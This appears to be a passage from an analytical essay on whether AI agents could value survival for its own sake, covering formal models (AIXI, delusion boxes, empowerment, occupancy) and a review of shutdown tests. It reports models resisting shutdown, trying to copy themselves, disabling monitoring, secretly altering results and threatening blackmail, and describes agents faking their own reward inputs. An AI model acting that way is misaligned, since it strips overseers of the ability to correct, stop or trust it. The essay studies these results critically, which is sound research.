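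### Ranking risks

Suppose a robot is camping on a mountain where an avalanche has a 1% chance of destroying it each hour. It could cross an ice bridge to a hut where it would be permanently safe, but it has a 5% chance of falling on the way. Using a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, we can compare its prospects with those of a robot already in the hut.

| Prospect | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
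| Permanent safety in the hut | 1 / (1 − 0.9) | 10 |
| One 5% risk, then permanent safety | 1 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 | 9.55 |
| A 1% risk at every step | 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) | 9.17 |

The robot should cross the bridge if the discount is above about 0.81, the point at which crossing and staying in the tent are equally good. With a discount of 0.5, staying is worth 1.98 and crossing only 1.95, because the later hours, over which the tent's small risks add up, count for little.

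Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers instead score an action by the probability that the agent will survive forever if it takes that action. The bridge scores 0.95, and the tent scores 0 because an avalanche will eventually come. But a tent with a 50% risk of an avalanche every hour would also score 0. If every option carried a constant hourly risk, the agent could not use these scores to choose the safest one, though it could use the discounted sum.

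Once the robot is in the hut, its goal no longer guides it. Learning the violin and staring at the wall are both worth 10, as long as both are perfectly safe. The robot would also have no reason to prefer a comfortable life to an equally safe life of pain.

The formula doesn't define "alive" either. Defining it as maximising one's expected time alive would be circular, so the designers must supply a separate test, such as whether the robot's battery has any charge.

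### Agents that keep their code intact

Whatever test the designers choose, the robot might find a way to receive the signal without passing the test. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) is about agents that can falsify their own inputs. These agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can describe, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying what an ideal agent would do.

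Ring and Orseau give their agents a "delusion box", which can replace what the environment sends them with anything they choose. An agent that seeks reward will set the box to show the maximum reward. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 out of 1 without the box, it will do this by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent whose goal is to predict its inputs correctly will also use the box, because it can feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. An agent whose goal is to learn about its environment mostly won't, because inputs it made up would teach it nothing about that environment.

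Next, Ring and Orseau suppose that the environment can overwrite an agent's code. They define a survival agent that receives 1 at each step where its code is identical to the original, and 0 otherwise. The goal refers to the agent's own code, but this is harmless, as it was for the robot with the two-page program, because the original code is a definite string of symbols.

By this standard, even correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's code would count as its death. If the code is deleted and later restored, however, the agent loses only the steps in between. Ring and Orseau imagine an environment that deletes the agent for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent thinks this is likely enough, it will never take that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless or even useful for survival.

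They then argue that the reward-seeking agent can behave exactly like the survival agent. They consider a simple case in which the environment can replace the agent's code only with that of a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the delusion box to show a reward of 0. The argument has three steps:

1. As long as its code is intact, the best reward-seeking agent sets the box to show a reward of 1, so it receives 1 at every step.
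2. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0 at every step.
3. So the agent receives 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is how the survival agent is defined.

Both agents therefore rank all their options in the same order. The reward-seeking agent still watches the outside world for threats to its code, but no longer has any other use for what happens there.

Ring and Orseau call this an argument, not a proof, and it covers an agent that already knows its environment. They think it also applies more generally, which is plausible where an agent can give itself unlimited reward and only interference threatens that reward. But the two goals still differ. If the simpleton set the box to 1 instead of 0, the reward-seeking agent would not resist being replaced, while the survival agent would resist as much as before.

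The agent whose goal is to learn also has to protect its code, but Ring and Orseau argue that it doesn't become a survival agent. It must stay intact to learn, but staying intact doesn't guarantee learning, so it has a reason to leave a safe place where it has nothing left to learn.

Keeping one's code is also different from keeping one's goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent anticipates the effects of doing so and judges the future by its current goal. Such an agent could accept a faster planning method that served the same goal. Ring and Orseau's survival agent would have to refuse it, even if faster planning would help it avoid danger.

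### When an agent prefers death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) find a different account of death already present in AIXI. The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers may stop producing output and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, meaning that it observes nothing more and so can take no further action. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, for example, the agent's estimated chance of dying at the next step is 3%.

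An agent that maximises expected reward provably behaves exactly as it would if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step. Nobody has to write this 0 into the agent, because its sum of rewards has no further terms after it dies.

Subtracting the same number from all of an agent's rewards usually doesn't change its choices, because it lowers the value of every option equally. For AIXI it can, because death isn't one of the rewards and its value stays at 0. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can either expect a reward of 0.5 at every step or die immediately.

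| Rewards | Value of living | Value of dying | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 5 | 0 | Live |
| 1 less for every step alive | −5 | 0 | Die |
| 1 less for every step, alive or dead | −5 | −10 | Live |

Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If its rewards are never negative and it can still get some reward, it avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If all its rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. They tentatively suggest that designers could use this as a safeguard by building an agent that destroys itself once it becomes capable enough, though they admit that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

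Even with positive rewards, such an agent doesn't put survival first. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which one action safely yields a reward of 1 and another yields 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. If each step counts half as much as the one before, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent should play safe. But if the risky action yielded 4, always taking it would be worth 4/3, and the agent should take the risk. Only an agent rewarded solely for being alive could never be led to take such a risk by a larger reward.

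Like anyone who reasons from past survival, an agent that has to learn about its environment can also underestimate its risk of death. Suppose it starts out thinking that its surroundings are equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 10% risk of death at every step. After surviving 20 steps, it should put the chance that they are dangerous at only 11%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk falls towards zero as long as it goes on surviving, even if the real risk stays the same. Only its own death would correct the estimate, and it can't learn from that. AIXI doesn't come to believe that it is immortal, though, because surviving teaches it nothing about dangers it has always avoided, such as jumping off a cliff.

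Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability is a chance of death. A program may stop making predictions even though the world continues, in which case the missing 3% would represent ignorance about what happens next. They also show that AIXI's usual way of valuing its options is a special case of a rule for deciding under this kind of ignorance. So even if we knew every choice AIXI would make, we could not tell from those choices whether it was allowing for its own death. Anyone who prefers the death interpretation has to decide how good or bad death would be at each point, since the mathematics doesn't settle this.

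### Counting options

Other researchers have tried to define a goal of having options. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed measuring an agent's influence on its own future observations. They wanted a measure that would apply to any agent that can sense and act, so that designers would not have to invent a new goal for each one.

Empowerment is the *channel capacity* from an agent's actions to its later observations. Engineers use channel capacity to measure how much information a telephone line can carry. Here the world takes the place of the line, and the agent is both the caller and the listener. If *A* is the agent's sequence of actions and *S* is what it observes afterwards, empowerment is the largest value of

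H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*)

that the agent could achieve by choosing how often to take each sequence of actions. H measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term is how uncertain *S* is before we know what the agent will do, and the second is how uncertain it still is once we know. Empowerment is therefore high when many different things could happen and the agent's actions determine which of them does.

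*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that if there is no randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. Suppose a robot on a grid can see which cell it is in, and at each step it can stay still or move one cell in any of four directions. After two steps in the open, it can be in its original cell, one of the four cells next to it, or one of the eight cells two steps away.

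| Position | Cells it can be in after two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Dead | 1 | 0 bits |

Randomness lowers empowerment. If the floor moved the robot to one of the 13 cells at random, regardless of what the robot did, the robot could still end up in any of them, but its empowerment would be 0 because its actions would not affect where it landed.

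A robot that seeks empowerment will usually avoid death, because death leaves it no options, but survival is not its final goal. Suppose it is safe in a corner, where its empowerment is 2.58 bits, and the only way to the open grid, where its empowerment would be 3.70 bits, is dangerous. A robot that sought only survival would stay in the corner. One that maximises the empowerment it can expect to have on arrival should accept a risk of death of up to 30%, since 70% of 3.70 is slightly more than 2.58.

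The designer also has to decide what counts as a different option, as with the two trains to Lisbon. If the robot's sensor showed only whether it was in the left or right half of the grid, its empowerment could never exceed one bit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit by including in the definition a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future the agent seeks to control. The number of steps also matters, because an agent that looks two steps ahead ignores a door three steps away.

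Empowerment measures how much an agent *could* affect the world. In *Empowerment – an Introduction*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out that the agent doesn't follow the pattern of actions that would achieve the channel capacity. The agent works out how much influence it would have from each position and moves to the position where it would have the most, but it need not use that influence. In a simple world without randomness, it goes wherever it can reach the most future states, and once there it has no reason to go to any of them.

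### Living for variety

In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) propose the *maximum occupancy principle*, under which agents try to use their options by doing as many different things, and visiting as many different states, as they can over the long run. On this view, moving around is part of an animal's goal, and eating is a means to keep doing it.

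Such an agent maximises the expected discounted sum of

α H(*action*) + β H(*next state*)

at each step. The first term measures how unpredictable its choice of action is, and the second measures how unpredictable the result is once it has chosen. The weights α and β determine how much each kind of variety matters. If β is 0, a step at which the agent chooses equally among nine actions is worth about 3.17 bits, and a step at which it can do only one thing is worth nothing.

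The formula doesn't mention survival, but the agent avoids death because a dead agent has only one "action", staying where it is. Suppose an agent on a cliff top has five actions. Four leave it on the cliff, free to choose again, and the fifth takes it over the edge. If it cared only about the present step, it would choose all five equally often and so have a 20% chance of dying. With β at 0, an agent that looks ahead with a discount of 0.5 should go over the edge about once in 18 steps, and one with a discount of 0.9 only about once in a million.

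So survival is a means for this agent, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes the principle as making rewards a means to continuing to live, but by living he means exploring. Such an agent would therefore gain nothing from surviving for forty years in a dreamless coma.

The agent's caution depends on how the formula measures the variety of its actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues considered measuring this variety relative to the maximum possible in the agent's situation. A living agent that chose among nine actions with equal probability would then score no higher than a dead one that repeated its only action. The researchers show that, with no other rewards, the best policy under this measure would be to wander at random and ignore danger.

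They tested the principle in several simulations. In the first, an agent lived in four connected rooms with some food in each, and lost a unit of energy at every step. It visited all four rooms, but when its energy was low it headed straight for food. An agent that sought only food stayed near one source most of the time, and one that moved entirely at random starved before it had explored much of the rooms.

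Three other simulations included a survival agent, which received 1 at every step while alive and 0 otherwise:

- A mouse had to get past a cat to reach its food. Both agents learned to lure the cat around an obstacle and then run to the food. The occupancy agent went around in either direction about equally often, while the survival agent went clockwise up to 90% of the time.
- A cart had to keep a pole from tipping more than 36 degrees. The survival agent kept the pole almost upright, as far as possible from the angles that would end its life. The occupancy agent swung it from side to side as if it were dancing.
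- A four-legged robot had to avoid falling over. The occupancy agent walked, jumped and spun, while the survival agent spent long periods hardly going anywhere.

These results fit the formulas well, since a survival agent that has found one safe routine has no reason to look for a second. But they don't show that an agent can have all this variety without becoming any less safe. The researchers made the survival agents act at random some of the time, and chose how often so that they would live about as long as the occupancy agents. Without these random actions, the survival agents would presumably have lived longer.

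The researchers also describe a simulation of "a basic form of altruism". An agent could open or close a fence that confined its pet, which moved around at random. The agent left the fence open about half the time when β was 0, and almost always when β equaled α. The word "altruism" seems too generous, because the agent counted the pet's position as part of the state of the world, and a pet that could wander further made that state less predictable. A randomly moving object would have given the agent the same reason to open the fence. In another simulation, a short-sighted agent with β above 0 was attracted to a room that moved it around at random, where an agent seeking empowerment would have had very little control.

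In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) extended the principle to agents that can't see everything relevant to their choices. Their agent lived on a grid of 25 cells with food sources in two opposite corners, and had to visit a source to find out whether it had food. It died when its energy reached zero. They compared it with an agent based on active inference, a theory on which agents try to reach the states they prefer while reducing their uncertainty. The active inference agent's only preference was to avoid having no energy, so its designers had in effect told it to survive.

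The active inference agent had a setting that controlled how strictly it followed its best plan. At the loosest reported setting, its movements were about as varied as if it had divided its time equally among 15 cells. At a much stricter setting, this fell to two cells, and the agent lived longer. With the setting chosen so that it lived about as long as the occupancy agent, it travelled between the two food sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the occupancy agent. An empowerment agent that looked five steps ahead also stayed near one source, because the other was too far away to affect its choices.

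Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that their agent achieves both exploration and survival, while active inference trades one for the other. This is true of the settings they compared, but an agent whose only goal was survival would still do better with a strict active inference setting. They also had to choose the occupancy agent's discount and set β to 0, although they say it has no parameter to tune. The earlier simulations show that both choices can change what such an agent does. Independent tests in larger worlds would be useful, because the world they tested is tiny and Moreno-Bote helped propose the principle.

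### What the formulas settle

All these models avoid circularity in their goals by describing life in terms that don't mention the goal, such as having energy left, having the same code or still receiving observations. None of them shows that its description is the right one. A designer who cared about an agent's memories, for instance, would want a different test from Ring and Orseau's.

The formulas also guide choice. The survival agent often rates several actions equally, and Ring and Orseau's agents break such ties in alphabetical order. Agents that seek empowerment or occupancy have fewer ties, because two equally safe lives can differ in how many options they offer or how much variety they contain. In each case, the ranking also depends on numbers that aren't part of the meaning of "survival" or "options", such as the discount or how many steps the agent looks ahead.

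The mathematics doesn't show whether an agent has reason to pursue any of these goals. Martin and colleagues' results make this especially clear, because subtracting a number from the rewards turns an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. Both agents have consistent goals and pursue them equally well, so if consistency gave the first a reason to live, it would give the second an equally good reason to die.

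Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that their measure of occupancy is the only one that meets certain conditions. For example, doing something rarer must count for more, and the occupancy of a long path must be the sum of the occupancies of its parts. The proof shows how to measure how much of the space of possible paths an agent occupies, but not why the agent should want to occupy as much of it as possible. They also argue that hardly anyone thinks the sole purpose of living things is to gain food or money. That is a fair objection to some theories of behaviour, but it is equally hard to believe that the sole purpose is variety. A child banging on piano keys produces far more variety than a pianist playing a sonata correctly, who has almost no choice about the next note.

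### Whether an agent that hoards options governs itself

An agent with more empowerment has more influence over what happens to it, but it can still answer to someone else, so empowerment is not a measure of autonomy. Suppose a company offers the robot on the open grid, which has 3.70 bits of empowerment, access to 100 new cells, any of which it can reach within two steps. In return, a supervisor will overrule the robot one time in ten, at random, and send it to an office instead. The robot's empowerment would then be 90% of the base-2 logarithm of 100, or about 5.98 bits. If it wants only empowerment, it should accept, although it would be giving up its sovereignty.

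A designer could try to prevent this by counting only the outcomes that nobody else can veto. The robot would then refuse the offer if the supervisor could overrule it anywhere in the new cells. But it would refuse because the designer had added answering to nobody to the definition, not because of the number of options. The change would also not give the robot any say over its own goal. Empowerment counts the cells the robot could move to, so the power to revise its goals adds nothing to its score unless someone includes those goals among the things it can observe and alter.

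A robot that only kept its options open would be an odd example of self-government, even if it had no supervisor. In one of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' simulations, an empowerment agent kept returning to the middle of a room, where it was well placed to go somewhere else, and left only to get food when its energy was low. This resembles what Hegel called the freedom of the void. Keeping several careers open makes sense for a student because she may later want one of them, but this agent will never want anything except to have options, so it will never have a reason to commit to one.

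An occupancy agent does use its options, but it chooses among the safe ones largely at random. A person who chose whom to marry by rolling dice would not be governing herself by her own judgement, however many candidates she had. If Taylor is right that choice matters only where some options matter for other reasons, more options would not help either agent.

Both measures make more sense for an agent that also wants something else. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv suggest this more modest role in the title of their paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. A robot that delivers medicines in a hospital might wait between deliveries in the middle of the building instead of in the basement, because it can reach more wards from the middle. Those options would become useful as soon as somebody requested a delivery.

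## Whether AI systems could value survival for its own sake

Ring and Orseau described an agent whose only goal, which its designers wrote into it, is to survive. Language models get their goals, if they have any, from training, in which developers adjust billions of numbers until the model behaves as they want, without writing down a final goal. Survival could therefore become a model's final goal without anyone intending it.

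### How a means could become an end

People sometimes come to want for its own sake what they first wanted as a means. A man who saves for his old age may still be saving at ninety, when he has more than he could spend. Training might have a similar effect on a machine. Suppose developers reward a program for finishing tasks and delete programs that often fail. A program that wants to finish tasks will try to keep running so that it can finish them. One that wants survival for its own sake will also try to finish tasks, to avoid being deleted. Both earn the same rewards, so the rewards alone don't determine which program the developers get.

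This shows that training could produce a final goal of survival, but not that it is likely to. Many training exercises end as soon as the model gives its answer, and a model that kept running afterwards would get no extra reward.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites an early study, from 2023, in which Ethan Perez and colleagues gave questionnaires to language models. Larger models more often expressed a preference for keeping their goals. Models also expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training. But these are only answers to questions, and a model trained on human writing may say it would rather not be switched off because people usually say such things.

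Training could also make a model resist shutdown without giving it any wish to survive. Researchers at Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, suggested that training on mathematics and programming rewards models mainly for correct final answers, and so may reward them for getting around obstacles. A model with this habit might treat a shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its task, like a missing file or a broken tool.

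### Land's claim about final goals

The philosopher Nick Land holds that drives such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, which are usually seen as means to almost any goal, are the only real final goals. He thinks nature has only ever produced final goals by exaggerating means, and that the highest final goal is intelligence, because it improves all other means.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, defends a version of this claim. It accepts that a highly intelligent machine could in principle want only paper clips, but argues that competition would not leave such machines in charge. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* makes a similar argument. It compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point, because the goal may last for a while but won't return once it is lost.

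A calculation shows how the argument is supposed to work. Suppose two groups of AI systems start with equal resources. One group reinvests everything and doubles its resources every year. The other spends 1% on paper clips each year and doubles the rest. After 100 years the second group has about 27% of all the resources, and after 500 years it has less than 1%.

The standard reply is that a common means need not become an end. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* asks us to imagine an alien who pays a million dollars for every paper clip we make. We could work out how to make a great many without caring about paper clips. Similarly, a machine that cares only about paper clips could work out how to survive and grow. If it reinvested everything for 500 years and made its paper clips afterwards, it would keep exactly half of the resources in the calculation above, because wanting paper clips puts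 it at a competitive disadvantage only if it spends resources on them during that time.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* anticipates this reply. It argues that even keeping the goal takes effort, because the machine has to work out again what counts as a paper clip whenever its understanding of physics changes. A rival that pursues only intelligence and influence supposedly avoids this effort. The extra effort may be real, but it could be tiny, and a machine that aims to survive has to do similar work. When it learns that it can be copied, merged or rebuilt, it has to work out again what counts as itself.

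Selection might even work against a machine that valued its own survival. Ring and Orseau's agent would refuse a faster planning method because adopting it would alter the agent's code. A rival willing to be rewritten would accept the method and become more capable. Natural selection likewise favours salmon that die after spawning. Land himself says that agents win by improving the machinery of intelligence rather than by copying its present state. If so, his argument supports intelligence as the final goal, and an agent with that goal might willingly replace itself with a more intelligent successor.

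Human evolution gives each side some support. If Frankfurt is right that natural selection made us love living, then selection has turned at least one means, survival, into an end. But it also gave us the separate desires that Schmidtz mentions, such as those for food and sex, and some people forgo reproduction by joining monasteries. So selection can produce a final goal of survival, but it often produces other final goals that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

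The essay concedes that a machine with a foolish goal might defeat all its rivals before selection could eliminate it, but argues that such a machine would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its descendants. Those tasks would require it to keep thinking, but its final goal could still be to make paper clips. The essay also names observations that would count against its argument, such as self-modifying systems that keep their original goals, or narrow-minded agents that regularly beat intelligence-seeking ones in complex environments.

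### Taylor's intermediate view

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that intelligence influences an agent's goals without fixing them. She rejects the strong orthogonality thesis, which holds that combining great intelligence with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal. She also rejects what she calls the "diagonality thesis", a view like Land's, which holds that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. The names "orthogonal", "diagonal" and "oblique" come from a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other.

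She argues against convergence on the grounds that even the theory of an ideally rational agent leaves open what that agent values. She gives more varied arguments against independence. For example, animals that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty. Like Totschnig, she also argues that an agent may have to reinterpret its goals as it learns more about the world. Paper clips are a natural category to a mind at about the human level, but might seem an unnatural one to a much more intelligent mind.

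Taylor doesn't claim these arguments are rigorous, and says the opposing arguments aren't either. The example of mathematical beauty shows only that some goals require a certain level of intelligence, which defenders of orthogonality can accept. The argument about reinterpretation is stronger and applies well to survival. A robot that learned about copying would have to reconsider what its survival involved, but becoming more intelligent wouldn't settle which account of survival it should choose.

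### Competing systems that change their own goals

A machine might also deliberately change its final goal to cooperate with others. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that wants only paper clips and promises to look after its programmers if they leave it running. They won't believe it, because it will have no reason to keep the promise once it no longer fears them. But if they can see it rewrite its goals so that it really cares about them, they may leave it running, and it may make more paper clips than it would have otherwise.

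Miller and colleagues think an AI will usually make such a change only if it expects to do better by the standard of its *old* goal, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see its goals at least partly. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would not care how others treat it, and Miller and colleagues accept that it could keep any goal it liked.

They then imagine a world of extreme competition:

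- Many AIs compete for resources that they need to survive.
- An AI that is even slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
- All the AIs have the same technology.
- They don't agree to limit the competition.

In a simple version, each AI meets a randomly chosen partner every day and does better if the partner trusts it. Let *p* be the share of an AI's goals devoted to influencing other agents, for example by making the AI a loyal ally. An AI with *p* = 0.51 gets slightly more resources than one with *p* = 0.50, so the second must raise its *p* or die. Its neighbours then have to raise theirs, and *p* approaches 1. All the surviving AIs end up with nearly the same goals, whatever they wanted at first.

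This follows from the assumptions, but they are demanding. The AIs would all be better off if they agreed on a maximum for *p*, and Miller and colleagues say we should be uncertain whether the AIs could enforce one. They also suggest that an AI might protect its original goal by making itself averse to any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its earlier goals.

Even in this world, the AIs converge on goals that help them survive, which is different from wanting to survive. Suppose one AI cares above all about its own survival and another cares above all about keeping its promises. If both promise to defend an ally, the first will desert when the fighting becomes dangerous enough. An ally that can see their goals will therefore choose the second, and that alliance may help it outlive the first. So the model gives a reason to expect that competing AIs will be good at surviving,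 and perhaps also that survival won't be their highest goal.

### Telling the two kinds of agent apart

Suppose a robot that delivers medicines in a hospital keeps away from the stairs, recharges its battery and moves away when a technician reaches for its switch. This behavior doesn't show whether survival is one of the robot's final goals, because it would do the same things if its only final goal were to deliver medicines.

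To separate these goals, we need a situation in which shutting down would serve the robot's other goal better. For example, we could offer to replace the robot with one that is better at achieving that goal.

| If the robot shuts down | Deliveries a day if it stays on | Deliveries a day if it shuts down | A robot that wants deliveries | A robot that wants to keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaces it | 80 | 0 | Stays on | Stays on |
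| A better robot replaces it | 80 | 95 | Shuts down | Stays on |

Miller and colleagues include a similar choice in a story about a reformed paper-clip machine. The machine worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism that will undo the reform. It considers destroying itself to prevent this, and decides against it only because the danger is very small. A machine that wanted only to survive would have had no reason to consider destroying itself.

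The robot might also have both goals. If it values staying on as much as ten deliveries a day, it will accept being replaced by a robot that makes 95 deliveries but not by one that makes 85. By varying the replacement's performance, we could estimate how much the robot values its own survival.

But the robot could also refuse because it doubts the replacement will work. If it thinks the replacement has a 20% chance of not working at all, it expects the replacement to make only 76 deliveries a day, fewer than its own 80. It should then refuse even if deliveries are all it wants.

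Taylor gives a general proof of this kind of ambiguity. We can make an agent think some possibility is more likely, make it care correspondingly less about what happens in that case, and leave all its choices the same. Suppose a robot in a basement thinks the chance of a flood is one in three. It would lose six hours' work if it stayed and the basement flooded, and one hour if it moved upstairs, whether or not there was a flood. A second robot that thinks the chance is one in two, but counts every hour lost in a flood as half an hour, would make the same choices.

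| Robot | Expected loss in the basement | Expected loss upstairs |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks a flood less likely and counts losses in full | 2 | 1 |
| Thinks a flood more likely and counts losses in a flood as half | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Both robots move upstairs, and they would make the same choice in every other case too, because the second robot's expected losses are always three-quarters of the first's. So we can infer an agent's goals from its behaviour only if we also know something about its beliefs. Taylor adds that people can change their minds about whether they are ultimately selfish or altruistic and keep behaving much as before, because most of what they do would serve either goal.

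A good test must therefore show the robot that the replacement works, perhaps by letting it watch the replacement for a month. It must also leave the choice to the robot, because a robot trained to obey would shut down on command whatever else it wanted. The robot must also believe the choice is real. If it suspects a test, it might agree to shut down because it expects to be switched on again and its makers might retrain it if it refused.

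The replacement shouldn't inherit the robot's code or memories, because a robot that identified with them could see the exchange as a way to survive. Finally, we could offer the opposite bargain, in which the robot runs for another fifty years but never delivers anything. If it accepts this offer and refuses the exchange, a good explanation is that it values survival for its own sake, though other explanations are possible.

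### Shutdown and replacement tests on language models

Researchers have tested how language models respond to shutdown or replacement, but the best-known tests were not designed to separate these goals. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Cheng Siong Chin reviews tests by Palisade Research, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), and Apollo Research (which tests models for deception).

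| Test | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 had a strongly worded goal and found messages saying that another model would soon replace it | It tried to copy itself in about 2% of runs and to disable its monitoring in about 5% |
| Palisade Research, May 2025 | Models solved a series of mathematics problems, with a warning that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown | OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow it |
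| Anthropic, June 2025 | Sixteen models handled a fictional company's email and learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair | Several threatened to reveal the affair |
| Palisade Research, October 2025 | The mathematics test again, with clearer instructions that allowing shutdown came first | Resistance generally fell, but Grok 4 still interfered in about 90% of runs |

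These models acted in ways that would have kept them running. But in each test, shutdown or replacement also threatened something else the model had to do. A model whose only goal was to finish the mathematics problems would still have had a reason to prevent the shutdown, just as the hospital robot has a reason to stay on when nothing will replace it. To distinguish that goal from survival for its own sake, Palisade could have told the model that if it shut down, a more accurate system would solve the remaining problems.

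Two of Apollo's other results suggest that o1 was mostly pursuing its assigned goal. In a test where this goal conflicted with what the user wanted, o1 secretly altered its results to favour the goal in 19% of runs. When the researchers removed the strongly worded goal, o1 tried to disable its monitoring in less than 1% of runs. If o1 had valued survival for its own sake, removing another goal should not have made so much difference. Apollo describes the tests as measuring what o1 can do, not what it is inclined to do.

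The models may also have misunderstood their instructions. If a model is told to solve every problem and also warned of a shutdown, it may be unclear which takes priority. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda raised this possibility in a July 2025 post, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which *Instrumental Choices* (2026) cites in its study of such behaviour. Under clearer instructions, o3's resistance fell from 79 runs to 7, which fits this explanation well. Grok 4's behaviour under those instructions fits it badly, though a model can also ignore a clear instruction because its training put too much weight on finishing the task.

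The best evidence for a wish to survive is probably Palisade's finding that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again, which Palisade called "survival behaviour". But a permanent shutdown also prevents a model from finishing its assigned problems later. The words "never run again" may also trigger patterns learned from the many stories in which a computer fights to survive.

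Role-play is an even more natural explanation of the Anthropic test. The executive's affair has nothing to do with the model's work, and a reader of thrillers would recognize it as material for blackmail. Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test. This counts against the idea that Claude was merely giving the researchers what it thought they wanted, but it doesn't rule out role-play, because a character in a thriller would also think the situation was real.

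A later experiment supports the idea that stories influence how AI systems behave. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that training Claude on examples of AI safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail in its test from 65% to 19%. More recent Claude models score zero or close to it. If Claude's behaviour depends partly on what kind of character it has learned to be, some of its earlier threats may have come from a different character, though they would still have been harmful to a real executive.

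Chin argues that the same underlying motive will lead to other kinds of behaviour, citing other bad behaviour that Anthropic has since found in its models, including tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. But helping someone commit fraud doesn't keep a model running, so although these findings are a good reason to keep testing, they don't show that a wish to survive causes all of the behaviour.

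In December 2025, Palisade moved its shutdown test to a physical robot and still found some resistance after telling the robot to allow shutdown. In one of two other designs from 2026 mentioned in the study of Qwen3.5-0.8B, researchers ask a model whether to replace a piece of software, casting the model sometimes as the old software and sometimes as the new. If the model favours the old version only when it *is* the old version, concern for the task can't easily explain the difference, since the better software is the same in both cases. This design comes close to the hospital test, although a model could still be playing the part it was given.

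In the other design, Yujin Potter and colleagues studied cases where a model acts to preserve *another* model. An agent that wanted only its own survival would have no reason to do this unless it hoped for something in return. Such cases suggest that at least some resistance to shutdown comes from something broader than a desire for one's own survival, such as loyalty learned from human writing or a general reluctance to destroy things.

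*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* uses a much simpler test, in which a small model must answer either KEEP or STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The researchers try to shift its answers towards STOP by altering its internal activity, without affecting its other work. They say explicitly that a preference for KEEP doesn't show that the model has a goal of self-preservation. Similarly, the larger tests show that some models resist shutdown in some circumstances, but not why.

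### Altman's protocol

Altman tries to detect a final goal of survival without relying on behaviour alone. He programmed agents to move around a 100-cell grid containing a goal and a shutdown trap. Some agents maximised their time alive, and others maximised their task reward. He ran each type 30 times and, for 100 steps per run, recorded the agent's position, action, reward, safety signal, closeness to the goal and whether it was alive.

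Altman then gave these records to a quantum Boltzmann machine, a statistical model that runs on an ordinary computer but uses mathematics from quantum physics. Its visible units hold the data, and its eight hidden units learn patterns in the data. He hypothesised that a final goal of survival is closely connected to the rest of an agent's behaviour, and so creates strong links between the two halves of the hidden units. He measured these links by the entropy, or uncertainty, of one half.

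The results look impressive at first. The protocol classified all the agents in the main experiment correctly, and in a rerun every survival agent scored higher than every task agent. But the printed formula can't measure links between hidden units. It gives the energy of the hidden units for observed data *v* as

H(*v*) = −Σ<sub>*j*</sub> [ *a*<sub>*j*</sub>(*v*) *h*<sub>*j*</sub> + Γ σ<sub>*j*</sub><sup>*x*</sup> ].

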